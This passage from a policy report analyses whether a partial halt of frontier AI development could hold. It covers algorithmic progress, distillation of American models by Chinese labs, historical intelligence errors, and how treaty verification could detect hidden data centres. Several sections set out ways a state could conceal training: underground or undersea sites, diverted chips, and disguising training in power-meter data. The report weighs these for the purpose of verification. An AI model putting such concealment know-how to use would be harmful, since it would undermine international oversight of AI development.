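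A country like China would probably progress faster than this. The largest runs in the experiment used 10^19 FLOP, far too little to show the benefit of methods that help most at large scale, and Patel and Han left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which produced many of the gains of the past two years. But they used only public data and published methods, so any outsider could match this slower pace.

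### What a fixed training limit loses

Better algorithms also weaken the compute limits that halting states set for themselves. If efficiency triples every year, then after five years a training run at the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty could produce a model as capable as one that takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train today, which is 3^5 = 243 times the limit.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Today's equivalent of a 10^24 run after five years | Time until 10^22 FLOP does what 10^24 does today |
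|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | About 10^25 FLOP | 10 years |
| 3 times | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 7.8 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.6 years |

The last column matters because the draft leaves runs below 10^22 FLOP unmonitored. If algorithms improve threefold a year, in a little over four years a developer could train, without telling anyone, a model that would break the treaty today. After five years at that rate, the permitted cluster of 16 H100s could do the equivalent of a forbidden run in about a week, compared with five years today.

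Better algorithms are the first of three reasons Scher and colleagues give for restricting research as well as chips. To keep the same level of capability out of reach, inspectors would have to cut the minimum size of the clusters they monitor by two-thirds every year. Eventually they would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could do and think nobody should.

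Their second reason is that progress sometimes jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. Gradual progress would give governments time to lower the limits, but a jump could come with little warning. The third reason is that someone might find a way to build AI that doesn't use today's deep learning and needs far less compute. Limits on large training runs would then offer little protection.

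Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. The obvious alternative is to lower the limits every year, but each cut would bring more of the economy under inspection.

In a partial halt, a ban on research doesn't stop researchers in the country outside the agreement, and the arithmetic doesn't account for their work. If they publish their methods, people in the halting states can read them. The limits would then keep getting weaker even if every member obeyed the ban, and members might have to tighten them because of discoveries made elsewhere.

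### Finding improvements with fewer chips

An outsider working alone would also have to make many of these discoveries itself, and AI research uses a great deal of compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review, which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm. An engineer who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has said that many ideas look good in small experiments but fail in large ones. Conversely, Gundlach and colleagues warn that an important method may look unremarkable until somebody tries it at scale.

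ChinaTalk disputes the idea that Chinese labs are more inventive, citing Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason for labs with less compute to find algorithmic improvements faster than labs with more. Chinese labs have produced some famous improvements, but American labs can adopt those and have produced many more. That is a good reason to expect the United States to stay ahead in a race. It is less reassuring if the United States halts, because labs elsewhere could then catch up even if they innovate more slowly than American labs did.

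If training budgets grow about fourfold a year, a ninth of the leader's budget is what the leader had roughly 19 months earlier, when American labs were making plenty of discoveries. China's shortage of chips would slow its research and rule out the very largest experiments, but its labs could still test new ideas.

In the model of *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), developers with little compute catch up because improvements spread across the field. Companies can slow this by keeping their best methods secret, but in the long run the followers still catch up unless shared progress stops completely. A research ban in the halting states would remove a large part of the shared improvements, but Chinese companies could still learn from one another.

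### AI that does the research

The outsider could also have AI do more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues set out when this would make progress feed on itself. Better algorithms affect the discovery of further improvements in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. Progress keeps accelerating without any extra people or chips if

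x + y × z > 1

Here x is the percentage change in the rate of discovery when algorithms get 1% better, leaving aside any help from AI. A 1% improvement in algorithms also raises AI's capability by z%, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by y%. In most industries x is well below 1, because people find the easy ideas first. If x were 0.4, AI's help would have to contribute more than 0.6 for the total to exceed 1.

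Because the test holds people and chips constant, it suits an outsider that can't buy more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues apply it using Epoch's index of AI capability. To meet it, each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate, from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. If the gains compound, ten points would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with four times at 15% per point. They call their estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation and add that the effect has been growing.

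Progress can speed up a lot without passing that threshold. If AI doubled how fast an outsider improved its algorithms, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold. An outsider with a ninth of the compute would then catch up in one year instead of two.

Compute could still hold the research back. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace research compute, using two models that give opposite results. In the first, labour is a good substitute, so a large workforce of AI researchers could make up for missing chips. The second accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. In that model, labs need labour and compute in nearly fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

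*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent runaway progress, but that software alone couldn't produce it if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. The paper also judges that newer systems are probably close to the threshold. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a limited supply of training data would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

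Epoch AI's essay tentatively concludes that compute would be a serious constraint, but its author gives about a 15% chance that automated research would improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a single year. At that pace, an outsider could make up a ninefold shortage of chips in about ten weeks. A halt that relied on the outsider's lack of chips would then fail before most governments had decided how to respond to the first warning.

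AI researchers need chips of their own, however, and an outsider has few to spare. If it moves half its chips from training to running AI researchers, its shortfall for a training run grows from ninefold to eighteenfold. At a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, it would then need 2.6 years to make up the shortfall instead of 2. To still do so in 2 years, the AI researchers would have to raise the yearly gain from 3 to about 4.2 by making research roughly a third faster. That seems achievable if labour can replace compute, but if experiments are the bottleneck, the outsider would be giving up the chips it needs most.

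## What a rival loses when the leader stops

ChinaTalk uses "drafting", the cycling term for riding close behind someone to meet less wind and save effort, to describe everything that Chinese labs gain by staying a few months behind American ones. If the American labs stopped, the Chinese labs could keep drafting until they caught up, but would then have nobody to follow.

### How a follower gains from a leader

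The best-known method is distillation, and it saves more compute than it used to. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now spend more than half their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many ways of reaching a goal and learns from those that work, which takes a lot of compute because so many attempts fail. A lab that uses distillation trains on another model's finished answers, so it can skip most of the failures. One small DeepSeek model raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% by learning from 800,000 examples. The teacher was DeepSeek's own strongest model, so the result shows how well distillation works but not how much the company took from American labs.

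Followers also save by waiting. Frontier labs pay a premium for the newest datasets and training environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises), but sellers often offer them to more buyers at far lower prices some months later. Methods spread through publications, gossip and staff who change employers. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small team of academics came close to reproducing within seven months using limited public information.

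tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, count smuggled chips, espionage and the help that Chinese developers get from using American models among the gains from the United States. They set all these against China's homegrown chips, talent and data. What matters for a slowdown, they argue, is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed, which today's gap doesn't reveal.

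A halt would affect each kind of gain differently:

| What the follower gains | What happens during a halt |
|---|---|
| Outputs of the leader's models | Still available while the models stay in use, but no better than before |
| Open weights | Available for good, with no stronger ones from the halting states |
| Research methods | Old ones keep spreading, but fewer new ones appear |
| Data and training environments | Existing ones get cheaper, but their makers lose their richest customers |
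| Experienced staff | Probably easier to hire, unless the halting states prevent it |
| Stolen weights | One theft is enough, since nothing newer replaces what the thief took |

### How many months copying is worth

IFP has made the most careful estimate of how much distillation shortens the leader's lead. According to ChinaTalk, IFP began with the past relationship between compute and capability, which suggests that a 16-fold compute advantage should give a 13-month lead. It then estimated that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months, leaving 6.5 months, which is close to the measured lead.

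There is little evidence for the second step. IFP calibrated it partly on DeepSeek's distillation experiments with R1, released in January 2025. Those experiments come from one company and are almost two years old, so they may not apply to every Chinese lab in 2026.

The first step depends on which compute ratio one uses. If 16-fold is worth 13 months and every doubling adds the same amount, a ratio of R is worth 13 × log₂R ÷ 4 months:

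| Compute ratio | What it compares | Lead from compute alone | Left for copying to explain, if the real lead is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | Top American labs and Chinese labs | 13 months | 6 months |
| 9 to 1 | All American and all Chinese compute | 10 months | 3 months |
| 3.5 to 1 | One leading lab on each side | 6 months | Nothing |

The first row applies if labs in the same country learn a lot from each other, and the last row applies if each lab works alone. The real situation is probably in between, so 6.5 months could be too high.

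Other estimates are similar. In an earlier IFP report, Fist and colleagues cite an American industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months to an eight-month lead, though the industry has an obvious interest in a high figure. In Hindustan Times, Saif Khan says that without distillation a gap of three to six months could almost double, which implies that distillation narrows the gap by at most three to six months.

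In December 2026, ChinaTalk concluded that China was six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't draft behind the leader. It suspects that the true benefit of drafting is a little larger than IFP's figure because distillation is only one part of drafting. ChinaTalk's estimate is a reasonable central guess, but if compute predicts a lead of 13 months and the real lead is seven, the difference could come from copying, Chinese inventions, or both.

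### Extraction in 2026 and the labs' defences

Chinese developers have almost certainly collected outputs from American models on a large scale. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing so. Helen Toner (2026), who leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, told a Senate committee in April that the three had used some 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected over 180 million messages in five months. MiniMax accounted for most of the first total, with about 13 million exchanges, and, according to Anthropic, Alibaba accounted for most of the second, with a campaign of 151 million messages.

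The FBI, the NSA and the American cybersecurity agency CISA backed the accusation on 8 September, calling the activity "aggressive, malicious and targeted", according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Beijing rejects such charges as baseless.

Counting messages doesn't show how much anyone learned from them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looked at what the three firms in the February disclosure had used Anthropic's models for, and found the likely impact very mixed. Anthropic listed DeepSeek first, but DeepSeek had used the models quite little. Many developers also use a stronger model for routine work such as cleaning up their own data, which helps them without transferring much skill. But the firms may have used other accounts, or other American models, that nobody traced.

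The labs say their models are now much harder to copy. Anthropic reports that new measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, and OpenAI says testers posing as attackers now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. Neither claim comes from an independent test. Even if Anthropic's is right, a 90% cut to 180 million messages would leave 18 million, slightly more than the total that caused the alarm in February, whereas a 99% cut would leave fewer than two million. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards, and Hindustan Times reports that the safeguards might cost the company 5–7% of its revenue.

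Coding may be the hardest skill to protect from copying, because customers have to receive the code they pay for. In ChinaTalk's view, it is also the skill in which Chinese labs have gained most from following American labs and have come closest to matching them.

The autumn of 2026 offered a rough test of how much these gains matter. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that a Chinese lag of three to six months might grow to nine. The best Chinese model scored 47 on one well-known index, against 65 for the best American one. But the US government had tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time as the labs improved their defences against copying, and Z.ai had reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. The index's method had also changed. It is too early to say how much of any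 widening of the gap is due to less copying.

### Catching up, then leading

During a halt, an outsider would first close the gap. Existing models would most likely stay in use, so the outsider could keep learning from them while the frontier stood still. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the age of the American model China has just matched can differ from the time China would need to reach today's frontier. Only the second figure matters in a halt. Seven months is a fair guess if copying continues as before. If the labs' defences held, or the halting states stopped serving foreign customers, it could take up to about 14 months. The AI Futures Project's estimate of about a year lies within that range.

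Once the outsider caught up, it would have to lead. Suppose that copying lets China reach the frozen frontier in month 7, while its own resources would have taken it there only in month 14. If copying only let it match American models, it would make no further progress for seven months, until its own research reached the same level. The table compares this with a case in which China never slows down. "Six months beyond" means the progress the leader used to make in six months.

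| Level China reaches | No slowdown after drawing level | Stands still until month 14, then continues at the old speed | Stands still until month 14, then continues at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The frozen frontier | Month 7 | Month 7 | Month 7 |
| Six months beyond | Month 13 | Month 20 | Month 26 |
| Twelve months beyond | Month 19 | Month 26 | Month 38 |

The table includes the last column because the speed of China's earlier progress depended on American ideas as well as American outputs. If the American labs stopped their research, China would lose both.

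Some people in the Chinese industry expect this kind of trouble. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it "difficult to truly surpass" the leader. Another outlet attributed the ban to fear of the White House, and he may have had both motives. In 2024, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek warned that China would "forever be a follower" unless it became more original.

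But a complete standstill is unlikely. Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that distillation also gives a follower a better starting point for developing later models. The skill Chinese labs seem to have copied most is coding, which makes up much of AI research. MiniMax already claims that one of its models helped with its own training, according to CNAS (2026). CNAS also notes that the gains from each round of distillation last, since other Chinese developers can then learn from the first one's model. Past copying could therefore speed up the outsider's own research even after there was nothing left to copy. The delay in the table is best read as an upper limit on the delay from losing models to copy. Losing American ideas would add to that delay.

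If the outsider did pull ahead, the halting states could resume development and copy it in turn. They would have more chips than the outsider and perhaps its published models to learn from, so their recovery would be easier than the outsider's advance had been. But copying would help little if the outsider stopped publishing as it approached superintelligence, when the halting states would need the help most.

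### Models nobody can recall

Published weights limit what a halt can achieve, because every outsider can start from them. In 2026 the best ones were mostly Chinese, so the lag of open-weight models and the lag of Chinese models are close to being the same measurement. Estimates vary:

- The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV.
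- Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, puts the lag at three to six months in Fast Company Middle East.
- Fist and colleagues put it at around eight months.

Rankings change too quickly to settle how much a rival loses when the leader stops. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on one index in July to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models.

The lag would also shrink after a halt began. Longpre says that much of the progress now comes after a company releases a model, through further training or by giving the model more time to work on each problem. Anyone outside the agreement could keep using these methods to improve published weights, even if the halting states strictly limited post-training at home.

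Released weights matter most for countries other than China. A state that has never trained a frontier model could start with one less than a year behind the frontier, although it would still need hardware and would have to learn how to build the next model. In an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an analyst points out that Kimi K3 runs on advanced chips hosted in the cloud, and that American firms make almost all of them. If the states that halted controlled those chips, they could limit how many copies an outsider ran and how much further it trained them, but they couldn't get the weights back.

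### Whether Chinese labs could advance alone

All this would matter much less if Chinese labs could keep up the pace without American help, and some good evidence suggests they could. They have made important inventions of their own, the best known of which is DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. Kyle Chan, in testimony to a US House committee, also cites original Chinese work on quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory and computation. In ABP Live's *China's AI Is Catching Up With the US Faster Than Expected*, Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a think tank, says that Kimi K3 owes much of its success to talent, infrastructure and resources, and plays down the role of distillation.

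More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference, and many of them work in the United States. A halt there would leave China without American models to copy, but it would also give these researchers a reason to go home, so China might gain some of the people who made those models.

Kimi K3 is less clear evidence than it first appears. The White House says Moonshot trained it on advanced Nvidia chips rented in Thailand and also used distillation. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). If the White House is right about the chips, K3 shows that Chinese researchers can do excellent work with American hardware, which the halting states might be able to deny them.

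Some arguments that China mostly copies are also weak. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a consistent lag of a few months points to a cycle of distillation and release. But Epoch AI has measured gaps of four to 14 months, so the lag hasn't been very consistent. A steady lag could also arise without copying if both countries increased their compute at similar rates.

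Most of the Chinese inventions people cite make an existing kind of model cheaper to train or run. One Chinese researcher quoted in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* says his colleagues are experts at this but still lack the "risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm". DeepSeek's history fits the description. A source told AI Under Heaven that the company would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT.

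How much this should reassure halting states depends on what superintelligence requires. If it requires a new idea as important as the ones behind ChatGPT, China might be stuck for years, because it has mostly refined other people's ideas. If it requires only larger and more efficient versions of present systems, China's skill at efficiency would help, and its shortage of chips would hold it back more than any lack of originality. ByteDance's ban on distilling outside models may provide some evidence of how much copying matters before any halt begins. If ByteDance's models stay within a few months of the frontier, copying was probably worth less than IFP and ChinaTalk estimate.

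## Whether halting states would know how far a rival had come

A halting state would have to act on what its intelligence services believed about a rival, and they might be wrong. The state might resume development or attack unnecessarily if they overestimated how close the rival was to superintelligence, or respond too late if they underestimated it. Governments have made both mistakes about weapons programmes, and declassified estimates and official histories show how large the errors were.

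### Six wrong estimates

| Programme and date of estimate | What officials or analysts believed | What was true | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb, 1942 | Germany might be ahead | Germany had given up on building a bomb in time for the war | The United States spent about $2 billion on its own bomb |
| Soviet bombers, 1956 | As many as 800 heavy bombers by about 1960 | Fewer than 200 | Congress added more than $900 million to the Air Force budget |
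| Soviet missiles, February 1960 | 140–200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961 | About four launchers | A large American missile build-up |
| Iraqi weapons, October 2002 | Chemical and biological weapons, and probably a nuclear bomb before 2010 | No stockpiles, and no nuclear programme since 1991 | The invasion of March 2003 |
| Soviet atomic bomb, September 1949 | A first bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably in mid-1953 | A successful test on 29 August 1949 | An American decision to develop the hydrogen bomb |
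| Iraqi atomic bomb, 1990 | Roughly five to ten years away | Perhaps one to three years away | An air campaign that missed most of the programme |

During the Second World War, secrecy made a small atomic programme hard to tell from a large one. The United States had good reason to fear a German bomb, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and Germany controlled uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia. In May 1942 James Conant, one of the scientists in charge of the American effort, warned that a delay of three months might be fatal. The German army had concluded early that year that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and German physicists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. American investigators were convinced that the German programme was small only in November 1944, when they captured a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg.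 The United States still carried on with its project and used the bombs on Japan.

In the 1950s, American analysts worked out how many bombers Soviet factories could build and assumed that the Soviet Union would build about that many. At an air show near Moscow in 1955, the Soviet air force reportedly flew the same few bombers past the crowd more than once, which made the fleet look bigger. The analysts lowered their estimates after American U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet airfields in 1956.

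The missile estimate failed for a similar reason. Soviet leaders boasted about mass production, and American analysts projected what Soviet industry could do. The first Soviet intercontinental missile was so cumbersome that Moscow deployed only a handful and waited for a better one. The U-2 flights had covered too little of the country to prove this, and they ended in May 1960 when Soviet forces shot one down. Satellite photographs then supplied the missing evidence, and by September 1961 American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers. The American build-up continued anyway. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who oversaw it, said in 1967 that with better information the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal.

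Before the 2003 war, analysts had little fresh evidence from inside Iraq because United Nations inspectors had left in 1998. They assumed that Iraq was still hiding weapons and interpreted ambiguous evidence to fit. They concluded that aluminium tubes meant for rockets were centrifuge parts, and they believed a defector who had invented a story about mobile biological laboratories. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and by early March had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, but this evidence came too late to stop the invasion that month. The mistaken belief that Iraq had such weapons was not the only reason for the war.

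The underestimates had different causes. In 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) knew little about how much uranium the Soviet Union had, and did not know how much Soviet spies had learned from the American project. Three weeks after the first Soviet test, it issued an estimate that the Soviet Union would have a bomb in mid-1953. Other parts of the American government already had evidence of the test, in radioactive dust that weather aircraft had collected on paper filters. Even so, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, some senior officials did not believe, or did not want to believe, that the test had happened until they saw corroborating intelligence.

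Iraq had used calutrons, bulky enrichment machines that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War, while Western agencies were mainly watching for imported centrifuge technology. International inspectors had visited only the sites Iraq had declared. When the bombing began in January 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites. Inspectors later found more than twenty, with help from an Iraqi defector.

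### How each error would affect a halt

With the bombers and the missiles, analysts knew roughly what the rival could build and wrongly assumed it would build it. Halting states could easily repeat this mistake by counting a rival's chips and assuming it was using all of them to train frontier models. In 1949 and 1990, the rival made progress in ways analysts had not allowed for. A rival outside the halt could do the same with a new algorithm or stolen model weights.

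American analysts underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War, and that mistake made them readier to believe the worst about Iraq in 2002. A coalition that had once missed a secret training run would probably overcorrect in the same way and believe later warnings too readily.

Overestimates have led states to build weapons they did not need and to fight a war over weapons that did not exist. Underestimates did less direct damage. The United States already had atomic bombs when the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949, and Iraq had lost the 1991 Gulf War before inspectors discovered how far its nuclear program had got. Surprise might do much more harm in a partial halt, since an outsider with superintelligence could leave nobody able to respond. A government that feared this would sensibly prefer a false alarm to missing a real advance, but each false alarm would put pressure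 on it to resume development.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how often this could happen. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the outsider comes dangerously close to superintelligence. The halting states' intelligence services would notice 90% of the time, but they would also raise a false alarm in 5% of the years when nothing was wrong. The yearly chances are then

real alarm: 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8%

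false alarm: 0.98 × 0.05 = 4.9%

About 27% of alarms would be real. The chance of at least one false alarm over 20 years would be 1 − 0.951^20, or about 63%. A long halt would therefore probably have to survive a convincing but mistaken report that the rival was about to win.

The halting states could demand stronger evidence before acting, but gathering it takes time. In the earlier example of an outsider that needs 24 months, they had three months to spare. If they waited four more months for confirmation, they would finish a month late.

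These six cases show that a rich state with large intelligence services can be wrong by years, or by a factor of more than thirty, about a rival it is watching closely. They are weak evidence of how often intelligence fails, because they are famous for having wrong estimates. Better information also doesn't always calm a race, as the model by Armstrong and colleagues showed.

### What can be seen of an AI programme

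Chips are the easiest part of an AI programme to count, yet estimates of China's supply span a wide range. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The low figure is roughly a quarter of the number China bought legally or made itself, which puts that number at about 1.2 million and China's total between 1.5 million and 2.8 million.

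If a rival's algorithms become three times as efficient each year, it would match a frozen frontier about seven months sooner with 2.8 million chips than with 1.5 million, a difference as long as the whole American lead. This assumes that it uses the same share of its chips for training in both cases.

Investigators can document only a small part of the trade in restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, enough to buy about 430 H100s at 2025 prices. C4ADS also found that the ultimate owners of one company, which had imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, may have ties to China.

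Governments can miss very large purchases too. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* describes how Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon from which finished chips are made. The US government learned of this only after Huawei had built up a sizable stockpile. News of planned American controls on high-bandwidth memory also leaked almost six months before they took effect, and Huawei bought a year's supply in the meantime.

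Large data centres are hard to hide because they need buildings, power and cooling. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of those in America from land-use maps, gas turbine permits and satellite pictures of cooling equipment, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Rivals might not publish such permits, so analysts might have to rely more on the pictures.

Published models are the most direct evidence of a developer's skill, since anyone can test them. But they show only what the developer was willing to release, which may not be its best. Research papers, job advertisements and the movements of well-known scientists also give some idea of what a company is working on, until it decides to keep the work secret.

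Three things are much harder to observe from outside, and they are what a halting state would most need to know. The first is an unreleased model, which is only a file on a company's computers. The second is a new training method, which a few people could keep secret. The third is how a company uses its chips, because a data centre training a new model can look the same from above as one answering customers' questions. *The H20 Problem* and Epoch AI's estimates are about hardware, and a government with a perfect count of China's hardware would still have to guess about China's best model.

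Modern War Institute thinks the first deployment of superintelligence will probably leave no sign equivalent to the radioactive dust from a successful nuclear test. It also thinks neither side is likely to have intelligence good enough to tell when a system has begun to improve itself. Researchers have no agreed way to measure even the current gap between rivals. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists "How can the US lead in AI capabilities be measured?" among about 400 questions that still need research.

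A halt could make published models less informative about rivals' progress. Chinese companies now have commercial reasons to release their best work, but a rival would have good reasons to withhold its best models if it feared sabotage or did not want to frighten the halting states into resuming.

### How small a hidden data centre could be

The most useful study of hidden data centres is by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*. They work at the Existential Risk Observatory and asked at what size each method of detection stops working. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts (MW), enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Below that size, the cooling equipment looks increasingly ordinary:

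| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Between the figures above and below |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | None that stands out; everything fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000–30,000 |

A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs about 2,000 square metres of floor. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A data centre a tenth of that size doesn't need towers, and an analyst would have to pick it out from many ordinary buildings. Electricity records wouldn't single out a small site either, because millions of commercial customers use about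 as much power as a site with 100 H100s.

These limits apply when nobody is trying to hide the building. If a state tries seriously to conceal a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the larger ones to be difficult to hide. By the earlier arithmetic, 10,000 H100s could finish a training run at the limit in MIRI's draft treaty in three days, while a run 500 times as large would take them four years. A state could therefore easily break such a treaty with a hidden site, but it would need a site near the top of the range to train a model well beyond the limit in a reasonable time.

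Sales records give a second check. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million were in China, without a named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace most of the rest and leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. But if those chips were as powerful as H100s and in one place, they could complete the larger run in two weeks.

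Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that nobody has studied active concealment well, so the real detection limits could be better or worse than estimated.

A state could try to hide a data centre from satellites by building it underground. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, caution that some ways of detecting underground construction can't show whether the site is a data centre. They estimate that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 MW. Reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might be able to power such a site without the public grid.

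The seabed is a less promising place to hide a data center. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could run 100,000 H100-equivalents under water. Submarine cables could easily carry the 150 to 200 MW the chips would need, and seawater would cool them well. Heat sensors probably wouldn't find the site unless the water was shallow and calm.

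Repairs are the main problem with running a cluster in a sealed capsule on the seabed. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging a part or cleaning it, which they couldn't do inside the capsule. A state could install many spare chips and connections, but this would be expensive and cause long delays.

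Building the site would also attract attention. The work takes skills similar to those needed for full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can build. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables the site would need, and anyone can track these ships by their transponders. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would be more likely to hide its chips underground or in a building disguised as something else.

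### Why outsiders are harder to judge than members

If China had never agreed to a halt, it would have little need to hide its training. It could train its models in well-known data centres, which the halting states could see from outside but not enter.

A member of an agreement would have to let others check how it used its chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests one such check. A meter outside the chips measures how much electricity they use, and a detector looks for the regular pattern that training produces when many chips work in step. When the researchers used the best method they found for disguising training as ordinary use, about one run in seven was still undetected after a day. The disguise also meant using 93% more compute to train an equally good model. A cheat would therefore take almost twice as long with the same chips and would still probably be caught.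 But halting states can't install this meter in the data centre of a rival outside the agreement.

The same difficulty affects most of the other methods that governments might use:

| Method | In a member state | In an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Available | Available |
| Aircraft | Available with permission to fly | Risky or impossible over its territory |
| Electricity records | Power companies can supply them | Only from spies, hackers or visible power plants |
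| Records of chip production | Inspectors can watch the factories | Covers only chips from factories in the coalition |
| Inspectors, cameras and meters | Available | Not available |
| Whistleblowers | The agreement can protect them | They would have to flee or stay hidden |

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that even a member state could hide chips from inspectors, by keeping them in a secret room at a declared data centre or moving them during an inspection. It suggests tracking purchases of the equipment that data centres need. Halting states could also track the purchases of an outsider that imports this equipment, but not of one that makes its own.

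The AI Futures Project has estimated how much compute a member could hide under Plan A, its proposed agreement between the United States and China, which would give each side inspectors in the other's data centres. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The discussion of *Additional Research for Plan A* quotes a more detailed estimate that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without leaving unambiguous evidence. The group says that its members had different intuitions and are still very uncertain.

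By Epoch AI's figures, the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the same shares would have been about 22,000 to 310,000 H100-equivalents. The group calculates that a project with such a small share of the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. This is somewhat reassuring about a member that cheats, but not about China if it never joined, because it could then use all its chips.

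Scher and colleagues propose finding chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power monitoring, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections. For a rival outside the halt, halting states would have to replace the reports and inspections with spying, which tends to be slow and patchy, and with defectors' accounts. A defector helped inspectors uncover Iraq's calutrons, and others revealed much of the Soviet biological weapons programme. But another defector helped mislead the United States in 2002.

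AI companies may leak more easily than weapons laboratories, since they employ many people who often change employers. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* notes that the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know about a development and with its importance. It also reports the objection that foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out about a secret project. This gives halting states some hope of learning how far a rival had come. But if AI took over most of the research, fewer people would need to know what it had discovered. Outsiders might then have the fewest potential whistleblowers during the most dangerous period.

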